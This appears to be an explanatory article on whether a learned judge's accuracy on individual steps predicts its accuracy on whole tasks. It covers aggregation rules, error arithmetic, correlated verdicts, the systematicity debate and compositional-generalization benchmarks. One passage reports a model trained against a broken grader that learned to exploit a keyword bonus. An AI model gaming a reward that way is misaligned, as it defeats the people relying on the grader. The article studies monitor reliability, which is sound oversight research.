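# Does a learned judge's accuracy on task steps predict its accuracy on their compositions?

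## Steps, whole tasks and what it means for one accuracy to predict another

A learned judge is a machine-learning model that grades the work of another system, usually a language model. Developers make one either by training a model on graded examples or by prompting a general-purpose language model to grade the work. The work may be a mathematical solution, a computer program or the activity of an agent, which is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, running code or clicking through websites. An agent's trajectory is the full record of what it did, observed and reported during a run.

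A step is the smallest unit that a judge grades, such as one line of a solution or one action of an agent. A composition, such as a proof or a completed task, is made of steps, and its correctness depends on how they fit together. Developers often measure a judge's accuracy on steps and then trust it to grade compositions. The two accuracies can differ, partly for arithmetic reasons and partly because some faults in a composition are not in any single step.

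Much of the research concerns reward models, which are judges that output numerical scores. An outcome reward model gives one score to a complete response. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) writes it as a function of the problem and the entire chain of reasoning. A process reward model gives a score to each step. *VersaPRM* (2025) defines it as a map from a solution with k steps to k numbers between 0 and 1, each scoring one step on whether it is correct and follows from the steps before it.

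People use judges to evaluate systems on benchmarks and to pick the best of several candidate answers. For example, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues sample eight solutions to each problem and keep the one with the highest score (*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, 2025). A judge can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error to increase a score. Judges can also be used to monitor agents as they work. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues check a judge's score after every action and stop runs that look likely to fail (*E-valuator*, 2025). On one dataset, this kept up to 90% of the agent's original accuracy while the agent generated 80% of the text it otherwise would have.

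### Why steps are cheaper to label

Training or testing a judge requires correct grades, which for hard tasks usually come from people. To grade a summary of a novel, for example, a person has to read the novel. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues split each book into passages, had a model summarise the passages and then the summaries, and asked people to grade one of these small tasks at a time. They estimated that collecting grades for whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per item.

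Agent trajectories raise the same difficulty. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that human evaluation gets more expensive as reasoning grows longer and interactions take more steps, and describes learned judges as a way to reuse human judgement across many trajectories. *MAADBench* (2026) gives annotation times for two benchmarks. In one, a first annotator spent 35 minutes on each trajectory and four checkers spent 20 minutes each, for a total of about 115 person-minutes. In the other, 184 trajectories took 84.3 person-hours, or 27.5 minutes each. Reviewers for *Counsel* (2026) checked errors that a judge had already flagged and still needed 20 to 30 minutes per trajectory.

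The saving applies to single steps, and it disappears if every step of every run needs a label. The 1,794 coding runs in *Failure as a Process* (2026) contain more than 63,000 steps, about 35 per run, and the researchers had a language model draft the labels before two people checked each one. People also don't always agree on where a run went wrong. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), pairs of computer science students who looked for the root cause of the same failed run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of the pairs were more than 20 steps apart.

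Whole tasks are sometimes easier to label than their steps. If a program can compare the final answer with a known one, or run the code against tests, outcome labels are easy to get, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes step rewards as harder to collect. The case for labelling steps is stronger where no such check exists. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from the machine-learning research organisation Ought, gives the examples of forecasts over decades and government policy, where outcome data is expensive or impossible to get. It compares these cases with the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, even though they had never watched such a telescope unfold in space.

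### Three senses of "predict"

The claim that accuracy on steps predicts accuracy on compositions can mean at least three things.

In one sense, step accuracy predicts how judges *rank* on compositions, so if judge A is more accurate than judge B on steps, A is also more accurate on compositions. A developer choosing between two judges needs only this ranking, which can hold even if both judges are far less accurate on compositions than on steps.

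Another kind of prediction is about *level*, which means computing the error rates on compositions from the error rates on steps. An operator who has promised that at most one good run in twenty will set off an alarm needs to know the error rate on compositions, not just which judge is best.

The third is about the *verdict* on a single composition, such as a proof or an errand: if every step is correct, so is the whole. Whether this holds depends mostly on the task. A judge that makes no mistakes on steps would still fail on a task where correct steps can add up to a bad result. Even when the task allows the inference, a judge may make so many small mistakes that its verdict on a long composition is worth little.

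One of these can hold when another fails. A computed accuracy level may be right on average over a thousand runs without identifying which runs are faulty. Rankings can even reverse, as Zhang and colleagues found among reward models for mathematics.

### Aggregation rules

A judge that scores steps needs an aggregation rule to turn the scores into one verdict. The table applies the common rules to two invented solutions, a long one with twenty steps that each score 0.95 and a short one with four steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9.

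| Rule | Score of the whole | Long solution | Short solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | lowest step score | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Product | all step scores multiplied | 0.358 | 0.365 |
| Average | mean of the step scores | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Last step | score of the final step | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Maximum | highest step score | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The product scores the short solution slightly higher, despite its dubious third step, because it penalizes length. Every other rule scores the long one higher. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compares four of these rules for choosing among mathematical solutions. The maximum did badly, as one would expect, since one good step cannot make up for an error elsewhere. The average did slightly better than the minimum, but the developers kept the minimum as their default, arguing that a single error invalidates a proof.

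The best rule also depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, and the errors are independent, the product of the scores is the probability that all the steps are correct. But Zhang and colleagues note that many process reward models are trained on automatic labels, which developers produce by having a model finish the solution several times from a given step and counting how often it reaches the right answer. A score learned this way estimates the chance of eventual success given everything up to that step, so multiplying the scores counts the same evidence repeatedly. In their experiments, using only the last step's score worked better for these judges, while the product and the minimum worked better for judges trained on direct grades of each step.

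Even exact step probabilities don't determine how often the whole solution is correct, because that also depends on how often errors occur together. Suppose each of the twenty steps in the long solution has a 95% chance of being correct. If errors are independent, the whole solution is correct 36% of the time. That figure rises to 95% if the errors always occur together, and falls to zero if no two ever do, because the twenty 5% chances of error then add up to 100%.

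### A baseline with independent errors

The simplest baseline assumes that errors are independent and that the judge flags a whole task if it flags any of its steps. The second assumption is the minimum rule with a cut-off. The judge's detection rate, d, is the share of faulty steps that it flags, and its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct steps that it flags. A faulty item that the judge does not flag is a false pass.

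A judge's discrimination, also called the Youden index, is its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. It is zero for a judge that ignores what it reads, however often that judge raises a flag. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic graders, explains that discrimination matters for training because, if a grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, the average learning signal is proportional to discrimination.

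Now take a whole with n steps, and compare a clean version with a version in which exactly one step is faulty.

1. The judge passes the clean version only if it raises no false alarm on any of the n steps, which has probability (1 − f)^n.
2. It passes the faulty version only if it misses the faulty step and also raises no false alarm on the other n − 1. That has probability (1 − d) × (1 − f)^(n−1).
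3. Discrimination on wholes is the gap between these pass rates. Taking out the common factor leaves

discrimination on wholes = (1 − f)^(n−1) × (d − f)

The first factor is the chance that the judge flags none of the correct steps, which shrinks geometrically with length. The second is the judge's discrimination on single steps. Agents' own success rates decay in a similar way. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026), a company's study of its own product, gives the textbook example of an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and so completes a ten-step task only about 60% of the time. A judge, however, can make two kinds of error, and it has n chances to raise a false alarm but only one to miss an error.

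Here is the formula for three hypothetical judges. Step accuracy means accuracy on an even mix of good and bad steps.

| Judge | Step accuracy | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: d = 0.90, f = 0.01 | 94.5% | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| B: d = 0.99, f = 0.10 | 94.5% | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.005 | under 0.001 |
| C: d = 0.99, f = 0.05 | 97.0% | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.08 | under 0.001 |

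Judge B is judge A with its two error rates swapped. The two have the same accuracy and discrimination on single steps, but on tasks of fifty steps A still tells good from bad fairly often, while B is useless. Step accuracy alone therefore cannot determine accuracy on whole tasks, and one has to know d and f separately. Judges' ranking on steps can also fail to predict their ranking on whole tasks. Judge C beats A on single steps by both measures but does worse on tasks of three or more steps.

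None of this shows up in the detection rate. Judge A seems to improve with length, flagging 90% of faulty steps, 94% of faulty wholes at fifty steps and almost 99% at two hundred. But its false alarms rise too, from 1% on clean steps to 40% on clean wholes at fifty steps and 87% at two hundred. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, found a more extreme case in a real judge. He planted faults in correct runs of a simulated customer-support agent and compared each faulty run with the clean run it came from. A small language model, told to check every step, flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all 100 of the clean ones. Its discrimination over the matched pairs was −0.012.

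If the judge outputs scores, an operator can move the cut-off to get fewer errors of one kind and more of the other. Longer tasks need a stricter cut-off. Keeping false alarms to 5% of clean fifty-step tasks requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per step. Sadhuka and colleagues set the cut-off from whole runs instead, without this calculation. They take runs known to have succeeded, record the most alarming value in each, and place the cut-off so that few of those peaks exceed it. They warn that well-calibrated scores, which match real frequencies of success, don't guarantee a limit on false alarms over a whole run.

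The assumption of a single faulty step has a limited effect on discrimination. More faults give the judge more chances to catch one, but discrimination still can't exceed the share of clean whole tasks that the judge passes, which is 0.61 for judge A at fifty steps.

### Averaging and shared bias

Averaging the step scores, instead of applying the any-flag rule, lets errors offset one another. Suppose each step score is off by a bias b, which all the steps of a solution share, plus a random error that is independent from step to step and has a standard deviation of 0.2. In the average over n steps, the standard deviation of the random error shrinks to 0.2 divided by the square root of n, which is 0.028 at fifty steps. The bias doesn't shrink, so if b is 0.1 on each step, it is 0.1 in the average, however long the solution is.

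Whether the bias does harm depends on how the judge is used. A judge that adds 0.1 to every solution's score still ranks candidates correctly, but it lets too many past a fixed pass mark. If it adds 0.1 only to solutions in a confident style, it will rank some candidates wrongly, however long the solutions are. Training is the worst case, because the model can learn to produce whatever gets the bonus. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which a deliberately broken grader rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python". The trained model got 0.6% of its answers right, against 85.6% for a model trained with a sound grader.

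Averaging also dilutes a single fault. If correct steps score 1 and a faulty step scores 0, one fault in fifty lowers the average by 0.02, less than the random error of 0.028 that remains. The fault's effect shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of steps, but the random error shrinks only as 1/√n, so a single fault gets harder to detect as the work gets longer. The average is therefore a reasonable measure of general quality but a poor test for proofs or payments, where one error can be fatal.

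### When errors are correlated

In practice, step scores are rarely independent, as Sadhuka and colleagues note of the judges they tested. Steps in the same run share a subject, style and history, so whatever confuses the judge at step 10 may well confuse it again at step 11.

This can reduce false alarms on wholes. Suppose judge A's false alarms all fall on one task in ten, where it wrongly flags 10% of correct steps. Its overall rate is still 1% of steps, but at fifty steps it wrongly flags about 10% of clean wholes instead of 40%, and its discrimination rises from 0.54 to 0.81. A false-alarm rate of 1% per step is compatible with any rate from 1% to 50% on fifty-step wholes. The upper figure is the sum of the step rates, known as the union bound. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of image generators, notes that when alarms at neighbouring stages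 of producing a picture overlap heavily, the rate for the whole process can be far below that sum.

Correlated misses do the opposite when the judge has several chances to catch the same fault. An agent that misreads a request may leave traces of the mistake in a dozen later actions, but those extra chances help less if the judge misses all twelve for the same reason. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyses repeated checks of one answer mathematically. In its example, half of all answers are wrong before any checks, a check passes 30% of the wrong ones on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. If the verdicts were independent, 0.24% of the answers that survive five checks would be wrong. With the correlation, 4.7% are wrong, about twenty times as many. The wrong answers that remain after four checks are mostly ones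 this judge is prone to pass, so a fifth check removes few of them. If the judge never catches some faults, reliability levels off below 100% no matter how many checks are added.

Measured correlations are large. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, using items that 100 people had already labelled. A standard formula converts the average correlation between their errors, φ, into a number of effectively independent votes:

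effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the result is 2.18. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% if errors had been independent and 71.8% for the best single model. As k grows, the formula levels off at 1/φ, here about 2.6, so adding more judges of the same sort barely helps. The same formula applies to an average over steps. Fifty step scores with errors correlated at 0.391 would carry as much information as two and a half independent ones.

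Kohli measured correlations between different judges on the same item. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between one automatic checker's errors on eight answers to the same question, which makes the eight verdicts about as informative as 1.7 independent ones. Gupta and Joshi caution that some of this correlation may reflect how hard each question is. Neither study measured the correlation between steps of a single run, which the any-flag calculation needs.

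### Local, relational and omission faults

Many faulty wholes contain no faulty step, though the discussion so far has assumed that each contains at least one. Suppose someone asks an assistant to book a train out on Friday, a hotel for two nights and a train home on Sunday, on any weekend in June.

The assistant might misspell the traveller's name on the hotel form. This is a local fault, which anyone can see by comparing that one action with the request. Or the assistant might book the trains for the second weekend of June and the hotel for the third. This is a relational fault, because each booking is acceptable alone but they don't fit together. Or it might book the outbound train and the hotel, then report that everything is arranged without ever buying the return ticket. This is an omission fault, because a required step is missing and no recorded booking contains the mistake.

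The baseline formula covers only local faults. In the case of the mismatched weekends, each booking is acceptable by itself, so a judge that grades bookings separately flags the run only by false alarm, exactly as often as it would flag a clean run. Its discrimination is therefore zero for any value of d. In the case of the missing ticket, the faulty run is one step shorter than the complete one, so it has one fewer chance of a false alarm. Discrimination is then −f × (1 − f)^(n−1), which is −0.006 for judge A on a task of fifty steps. The judge is therefore slightly more likely to pass the incomplete run than the complete one.

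A judge's average performance therefore depends on the mix of faults. If half of the faulty runs contain a local fault and half a relational one, judge A's discrimination at fifty steps falls from 0.54 to 0.27. A test on isolated steps can't measure that mix, because its items never include relational or omission faults.

If a step judge sees the train booking while it grades the hotel booking, it can spot the clash of dates at the later step, and the relational fault becomes something like a local one. *VersaPRM* assumes a judge that sees earlier steps, because its definition of a process reward model requires a step to follow from earlier ones. Omissions are harder to turn into local faults because there is no natural step at which to record them. Mohammadi had to assign a step to the fault in runs that stop too early, and he chose the agent's last action. A judge that instead names the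 missing next action has identified the problem correctly, but the scoring counts its answer as a miss.

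## Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about systematic thought, applied to a judge

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that anyone who can think certain thoughts can also think others made of the same parts. They also argued that connectionist models, which are neural networks of simple units joined by weighted connections, could not explain why. Russin, Williams and colleagues point out in *From Frege to ChatGPT* (2024) that today's language models share this basic design. Researchers now ask whether the same objection applies to these models, some of which are used as judges.

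### The argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast networks with "classical" models of the mind, which work like conventional computers. A classical model's representations have parts, and the meaning of the whole depends on what the parts mean and how they fit together. Its operations also depend on that structure. For example, a classical machine can apply the rule "whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears, write P" to any P and Q, however long. In a simple network, one unit might stand for A&B and activate another that stands for A through a connection between them. The network then infers A from A&B, but the unit for A&B doesn't contain the unit for A, and inferring C from C&D takes another connection.

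The argument has five premises:

1. Thought is productive, meaning that people can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences with a finite brain.
2. Thought is systematic, so whoever can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John".
3. Classical models explain both properties. The two sentences have the same words and the same grammar, so anyone who has mastered these can understand both.
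4. A network without structured representations doesn't explain them, because it could have a unit for one thought and none for the other.
5. A network with structured representations, and operations sensitive to that structure, merely implements a classical model, in the way that a computer's circuits implement a program.

Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that connectionism is either a false theory of the mind or a theory of the hardware it runs on.

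Connectionists disputed the first premise. David Rumelhart and James McClelland pointed out that people can hardly process a sentence like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn blame limited memory, since people easily follow "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which also nests one clause inside another. They add that people often do better with pencil and paper, as one would expect if they know the rule but run out of memory. Still, they don't insist on productivity, and rest their case on systematicity, which doesn't require assuming unlimited abilities.

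To show what an unsystematic mind would be like, Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine someone who learns English from a huge phrase book. This person might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have such gaps in their grammar, though they do in their vocabulary. For example, they might know "cat" but not "deciduous conifer". Fodor and Pylyshyn expect animals to be systematic too, so an animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle should also be able to learn the reverse.

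For the fourth premise, Fodor and Pylyshyn consider a network with one unit for each person in each role, such as John-as-agent and Mary-as-patient. These units distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". But "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates the same units as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because nothing records who is loved and who is hated. Separate units for each combination would solve this, but the network would need about as many units as there are sentences. A designer could also build only networks that can represent both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" or neither. Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that this stipulates systematicity without explaining it.

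### Smolensky's reply and the dispute over it

The best-known reply came from Paul Smolensky, who argued that a network can represent structure without giving each part its own unit. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), he describes units that each multiply one feature of a role by one feature of whatever fills it. The network then adds these products across all the roles in the sentence.

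This invented example leaves out the verb. Let John be (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1), and let the role of lover be (0.6, 0.8) and the role of beloved (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying each of a person's two features by each of a role's two features gives four products, so the network needs four units.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Mary as beloved | 2.4 | −1.8 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
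| "John loves Mary" (sum of the rows above) | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| "Mary loves John" | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 | −0.4 |

The two sentences produce different patterns, although no unit stands for John. Multiplying the first sentence's pattern by the lover role recovers the lover: 3.0 × 0.6 − 1.0 × 0.8 = 1 and 2.0 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 2, which is John's vector (1, 2). This works because the two role vectors are perpendicular and have length one.

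In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) argue that connectionists face a dilemma. If connectionists can't account for systematicity, they have no adequate theory of cognition, and if they account for it with processes sensitive to constituent structure, they have at best an implementation of a classical model. Fodor and McLaughlin also deny that Smolensky's patterns contain real constituents, because "John" never appears in them as a separate item with causal effects. And even if a designer can wire a network to be systematic, the same architecture also allows networks that aren't. In their view, a theory of the mind has to explain why thought *must* be systematic, not just how it could be.

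Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, replies to the 1988 argument that its conclusion is too broad. The argument starts with networks in which each unit stands for one concept and extends the conclusion to all networks, including those that implement classical machines. But Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that networks implementing classical machines can have structured meanings, so the conclusion can't hold for all networks.

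He also built a counterexample. One network compressed sentences such as "John loves Michael" into patterns over 13 units, and a second learned to turn the pattern of an active sentence directly into the pattern of its passive form. After training on 75 pairs, the second network converted all 50 remaining active sentences correctly, without first extracting the words. It did equally well from passive to active. But the test was fairly easy. The first network had trained on all 250 sentences, so only the second was tested on new ones. And with five names and five verbs, there were only 125 possible active sentences, so the 75 used in training almost certainly included each name as both subject and object.

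As for necessity, Chalmers points out that a human brain wired differently might not be systematic either. He says the relevant question is whether networks of the right kind would develop under normal conditions, and nobody knew enough about development to answer it. The dispute continued, with Guarini defending Smolensky's approach in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* and Fodor (1997) maintaining in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* that it still didn't work.

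### Is thought really so systematic?

*Connectionism and the language of thought* reports that some connectionists rejected the challenge because they thought the alleged regularities were spurious. Fodor and Pylyshyn concede that nobody knows exactly how systematic natural languages are. For example, knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help in understanding the idiom "kicked the bucket". Smolensky went further and expected the representation of "coffee" to differ between a can with coffee, a tree with coffee and a man with coffee.

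Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that reasoning depends on stable meanings. For example, turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" changed its meaning between the premises, it would be hard to see why the conclusion follows. *Systematicity redux* (2009) also defends the claim that thought is systematic. Idioms are real exceptions to stable meaning, but a mind in which every word worked like an idiom could hardly reason.

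### Systematic behaviour and systematic representation

Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, distinguish two claims that researchers often treat as one. Behavioural systematicity means that a model responds correctly to related combinations. Representational systematicity, which Fodor and Pylyshyn argued for, means that the model's internal states have reusable parts. The distinction resembles the one in linguistics between performance (what speakers do) and competence (the knowledge behind it).

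Behaviour is weak evidence of representation if the test is too small. Russin and colleagues describe a toy language, due to the philosopher Gareth Evans, whose ten names and ten predicates form a hundred sentences. One speaker knows the twenty words and how to combine them, and another has memorised the meanings of all hundred sentences. The two behave identically on those sentences. To tell them apart, Evans proposes teaching both a new sentence with an unfamiliar name and seeing who can understand that name with the other predicates.

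Most benchmarks score a model's outputs without examining its internal states. Vegner and colleagues argue that high scores often have explanations other than systematic representations. Some animals seemed to grasp "same" and "different" in a matching task, but were responding to how varied the items were. Simple tricks can also produce good scores on SCAN, a popular test with artificial commands. A low score is ambiguous too, because a model may have systematic representations and be unable to use them, just as a distracted child may fail a test of something they know.

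Vegner and colleagues also classify how new the test combinations are, using three levels that Hadley proposed in 1994. Weak systematicity covers new combinations in which each word keeps a grammatical position it had in training. Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences with embedded clauses. Strong systematicity also covers words in positions they never had in training, as when a word that was always a subject appears as an object. Vegner and colleagues find that many benchmarks require only the lower levels.

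Studies of models' internal states give mixed results. Vegner and colleagues cite work that found "binding vectors", which large language models use to connect the entities in a text. They also cite a study of a model trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. The model was excellent at predicting the next turn even though it had learned a map of the city with impossible roads. When researchers forced it to take detours, far fewer of its routes were valid.

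### What a systematic judge would do

None of these writers discusses judges, so extending the argument to them is an inference.

Suppose an agent has to move customer records to a new server. Copying the records and then erasing the old server is a normal migration, but erasing the server first destroys the data. A systematic judge would use the same knowledge of what copying and erasing do to grade both orders, so it would pass the first and fail the second. If it could grade only the usual order correctly, it would resemble the phrase-book speaker.

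If a judge scores each action in isolation, and the scores are combined by taking their minimum, product, average or maximum, it cannot distinguish two orders of the same actions, because these rules ignore order. Fodor and Pylyshyn's network has the same problem when two different sentences activate the same units. The last-step rule can distinguish two orders only if they end with different actions. A judge that sees the earlier actions when it scores each one can do better.

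A judge can also have a version of the network's trouble with two sentences at once. Suppose someone asks an agent to pay Smith £500 and Jones £50, and it pays Smith £50 and Jones £500. A judge that only checks whether every name and amount from the request appears in the record will pass this run.

Even so, systematicity would not make accuracy on steps a guide to accuracy on compositions. It links the ability to understand one sentence, such as "John loves Mary", with the ability to understand another, such as "Mary loves John", and Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute it to knowing the grammar, not the vocabulary. Someone who knows every word of a language may still be unable to understand its sentences. Likewise, a judge may correctly identify what each action does and still miss how two actions interact. If a judge is systematic, a developer can reasonably extrapolate from the compositions tested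 to others with the same structure, such as from one pair of servers to another.

The dispute over necessity matters in practice to a judge's developer. Chalmers needed only one good example, so he could dismiss unsystematic networks as the wrong models of the mind. A developer has to find out whether a particular judge is systematic, because if the architecture allows both kinds of network, success with one judge doesn't guarantee success with the next.

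### Where the analogy is weak

Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss the ability to both produce and understand sentences. A judge reads a finished composition and need not be able to produce one, which can make its task much easier. In the server example, it could check whether the new server holds all the records and ignore the order of the actions. An unsystematic judge may therefore be adequate for tasks that can be judged by their final state alone, but its success on those tasks is poor evidence that it followed the steps.

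A speaker has to work out the structure of a sentence, but a judge often receives an agent's trajectory as a numbered list of actions, which ordinary software can pass to it one by one. The structure is then in the list and the software, much as in a classical machine. Chalmers would count such a system as an implementation of the classical approach, since he says the same of networks that must split a representation into its parts before working on it. The judge can apply the same check to an action wherever it comes in the run. But a numbered list doesn't show, for example, that action 40 relies on a file that action 7 deleted, so the judge still has to find the relations between steps.

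Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument requires a word to contribute roughly the same meaning to each sentence, as "John" does. But whether an action is *correct* can depend entirely on what came before, as with erasing the server, so a grade for the action alone is more like Smolensky's "coffee" than like "John".

Systematicity also concerns what someone is able to understand, not how often they make mistakes. A judge could treat both orders of every pair alike and still raise occasional false alarms, which add up over a long task. Success with two actions also doesn't guarantee success with two hundred. Fodor and Pylyshyn could attribute such failures to limited memory without changing their theory, but the operator would still get the wrong verdict.

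Finally, it is hard to tell which combinations are new to a judge built on a large language model, because its training text may already include many examples of both orders. Vegner and colleagues make the same point about large pre-trained models, and suggest limiting claims of strong systematicity to models that researchers have themselves trained on known data.

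## Benchmarks that train on parts and test on new combinations

The dispute about systematic thought eventually led to experiments in which researchers train a network on some combinations of parts and test it on others. If it does well on the new combinations, they credit it with compositional generalization. Russin and colleagues note that Evans's test with an unfamiliar name is very similar.

Most of these tests score systems that produce answers, such as translations or lists of actions. A judge only has to accept or reject an answer, so its scores may drop more or less than theirs on new combinations.

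### Translating commands into actions

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English that a network has to translate into actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. "Opposite left" adds two left turns before the jump, "thrice" repeats the walk, and "and" puts one sequence after the other. Replacing "and" with "after" would put the walking first. The commands use only 13 words, so a network that has learned what each one contributes can translate every command.

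Lake and Baroni tried 180 variants of recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time. They split the commands into training and test sets in several ways. The table gives the average score of the best variant on each test.

| Test commands | Score |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Longer commands with "turn left", which the network had practised only by itself | 90.3% |
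| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Longer commands with "jump", which the network had practised only by itself | 1.2% |

The random test is easy because nearly every piece of a test command also appears in training. Vegner and colleagues suspect the test requires only weak systematicity, the lowest of Hadley's three levels.

The scores for "turn left" and "jump" are very different, though the two tests look alike. The left-turn action also occurs in the translations of other training commands, such as "walk left", so the network is trained on examples that combine it with other actions. The jump action occurs only as the translation of the single word "jump". Training on that word alone didn't help, even though it made up about a tenth of the training. The score rose to 38.3% when the training included 8 different commands that combined "jump" with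 other words, and to 88.4% with 32.

Even a network that did well with "turn left" failed in an odd way. It could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". A person who understood the first command would probably not fail on the second.

On long commands, the best network failed partly because it stopped at the wrong point. When Lake and Baroni forced it to produce the right number of actions, its score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. Its score was still lower on longer sequences, falling from 96% for 24 actions to 23% for 48.

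Good scores on SCAN are also open to doubt. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a response to Lake and Baroni, argues that the benchmark doesn't necessarily test strong generalization.

### Measuring how new a combination is

*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) measures how much the test differs from the training, whereas SCAN's designers chose the difference by hand. Its dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), has 239,357 questions, many about films, that a network has to translate into database queries. A program generated the questions from a set of rules, so the researchers know which rules went into each one. They call the rules atoms and the ways of combining them compounds.

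Suppose a network trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" A suitable test would ask "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", which rearrange the same parts. To find such splits in a large dataset, Keysers and colleagues use a measure of divergence:

divergence = 1 − Σ p^α × q^(1−α)

Here p is an item's frequency in the training set, q is its frequency in the test set, and the sum runs over all atoms or all compounds. The result is 0 if the frequencies match and 1 if the two sets share no items. For atoms, α is 0.5, which treats the two sets alike. For compounds, α is 0.1, because it matters most whether a compound appears in the training set at all.

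An invented example with two compounds shows the effect of α. One compound makes up 90% of the test set but 10% of the training set. With α at 0.1, the divergence is 0.15, and it rises to 0.87 if that compound is absent from the training set. With α at 0.5, the figures are 0.40 and 0.68.

Keysers and colleagues then built splits with an atom divergence of at most 0.02 and a compound divergence of about 0.7. Three kinds of network, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models, scored 97% to 99% on a random split and 15% to 19% on the hardest splits. The parts were about equally familiar in both cases, so knowledge of the parts can't explain the difference. Compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy across splits, compared with 11% to 22% for differences in length.

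The most common mistake was leaving out a clause. For instance, one question asked who "executive produced and edited" three films, and the best network left out "executive produced". A judge could easily miss an omission fault like this if it checked the query one line at a time.

### New words, new structures and longer inputs

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, train networks to translate English sentences into logical formulas and test them on 21 kinds of new combination. They distinguish combinations that put a familiar word in a new place in a familiar structure from those whose structure is new. In the first group, for example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training, and the test uses it as an object. In the second, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only within objects in training, and the test uses them as subjects.

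The networks scored 96% to 99% on ordinary test sentences and, on average, 16% to 35% on the new combinations. Nearly all their correct answers on the new combinations were for sentences that put familiar words in new positions, and scores on sentences with new structures were close to zero. A transformer with five times as many parameters did no better. Training on 100 examples of each word instead of one helped a lot, but only with words in new positions.

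An average over the 21 kinds would hide both this division and how much chance affects scores. Networks of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting points, had scores with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 percentage points.

COGS counts an answer as correct only if the formula matches exactly. *ReCOGS* (2023) finds that incidental details of how the formulas are written strongly affect scores, so some failures may have little to do with meaning.

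*Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) defines five tests. The networks carry out editing instructions on strings of letters. For example, "swap F G H" exchanges the first and last letters to give H G F, and "repeat I J" gives I J I J. Instructions can contain other instructions.

| Test | What the score measures | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
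| Ordinary test set | Correct outputs | 79% | 85% | 92% |
| Systematicity | Correct outputs when two functions appear side by side for the first time | 53% | 56% | 72% |
| Productivity | Correct outputs on longer inputs than in training | 30% | 31% | 50% |
| Substitutivity | Same output after swapping in a synonym known only from very short inputs | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| Localism | Same output whether or not the network has to process the parts first | 46% | 59% | 54% |
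| Overgeneralisation | Tendency to apply a general rule to exceptions | 68% | 79% | 88% |

All three networks reached the maximum score on the parts (instructions with a single function), so these scores did not indicate that the transformer would beat the recurrent network by 13 points on the ordinary test set and by 20 on longer inputs.

Localism is the closest of the five to what a step judge does, because grading steps separately assumes that a part contributes the same thing alone as it does within the whole. The transformer was the most accurate network on the ordinary test set, but it met this condition only 54% of the time, less often than the convolutional network.

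### Learning to learn new words

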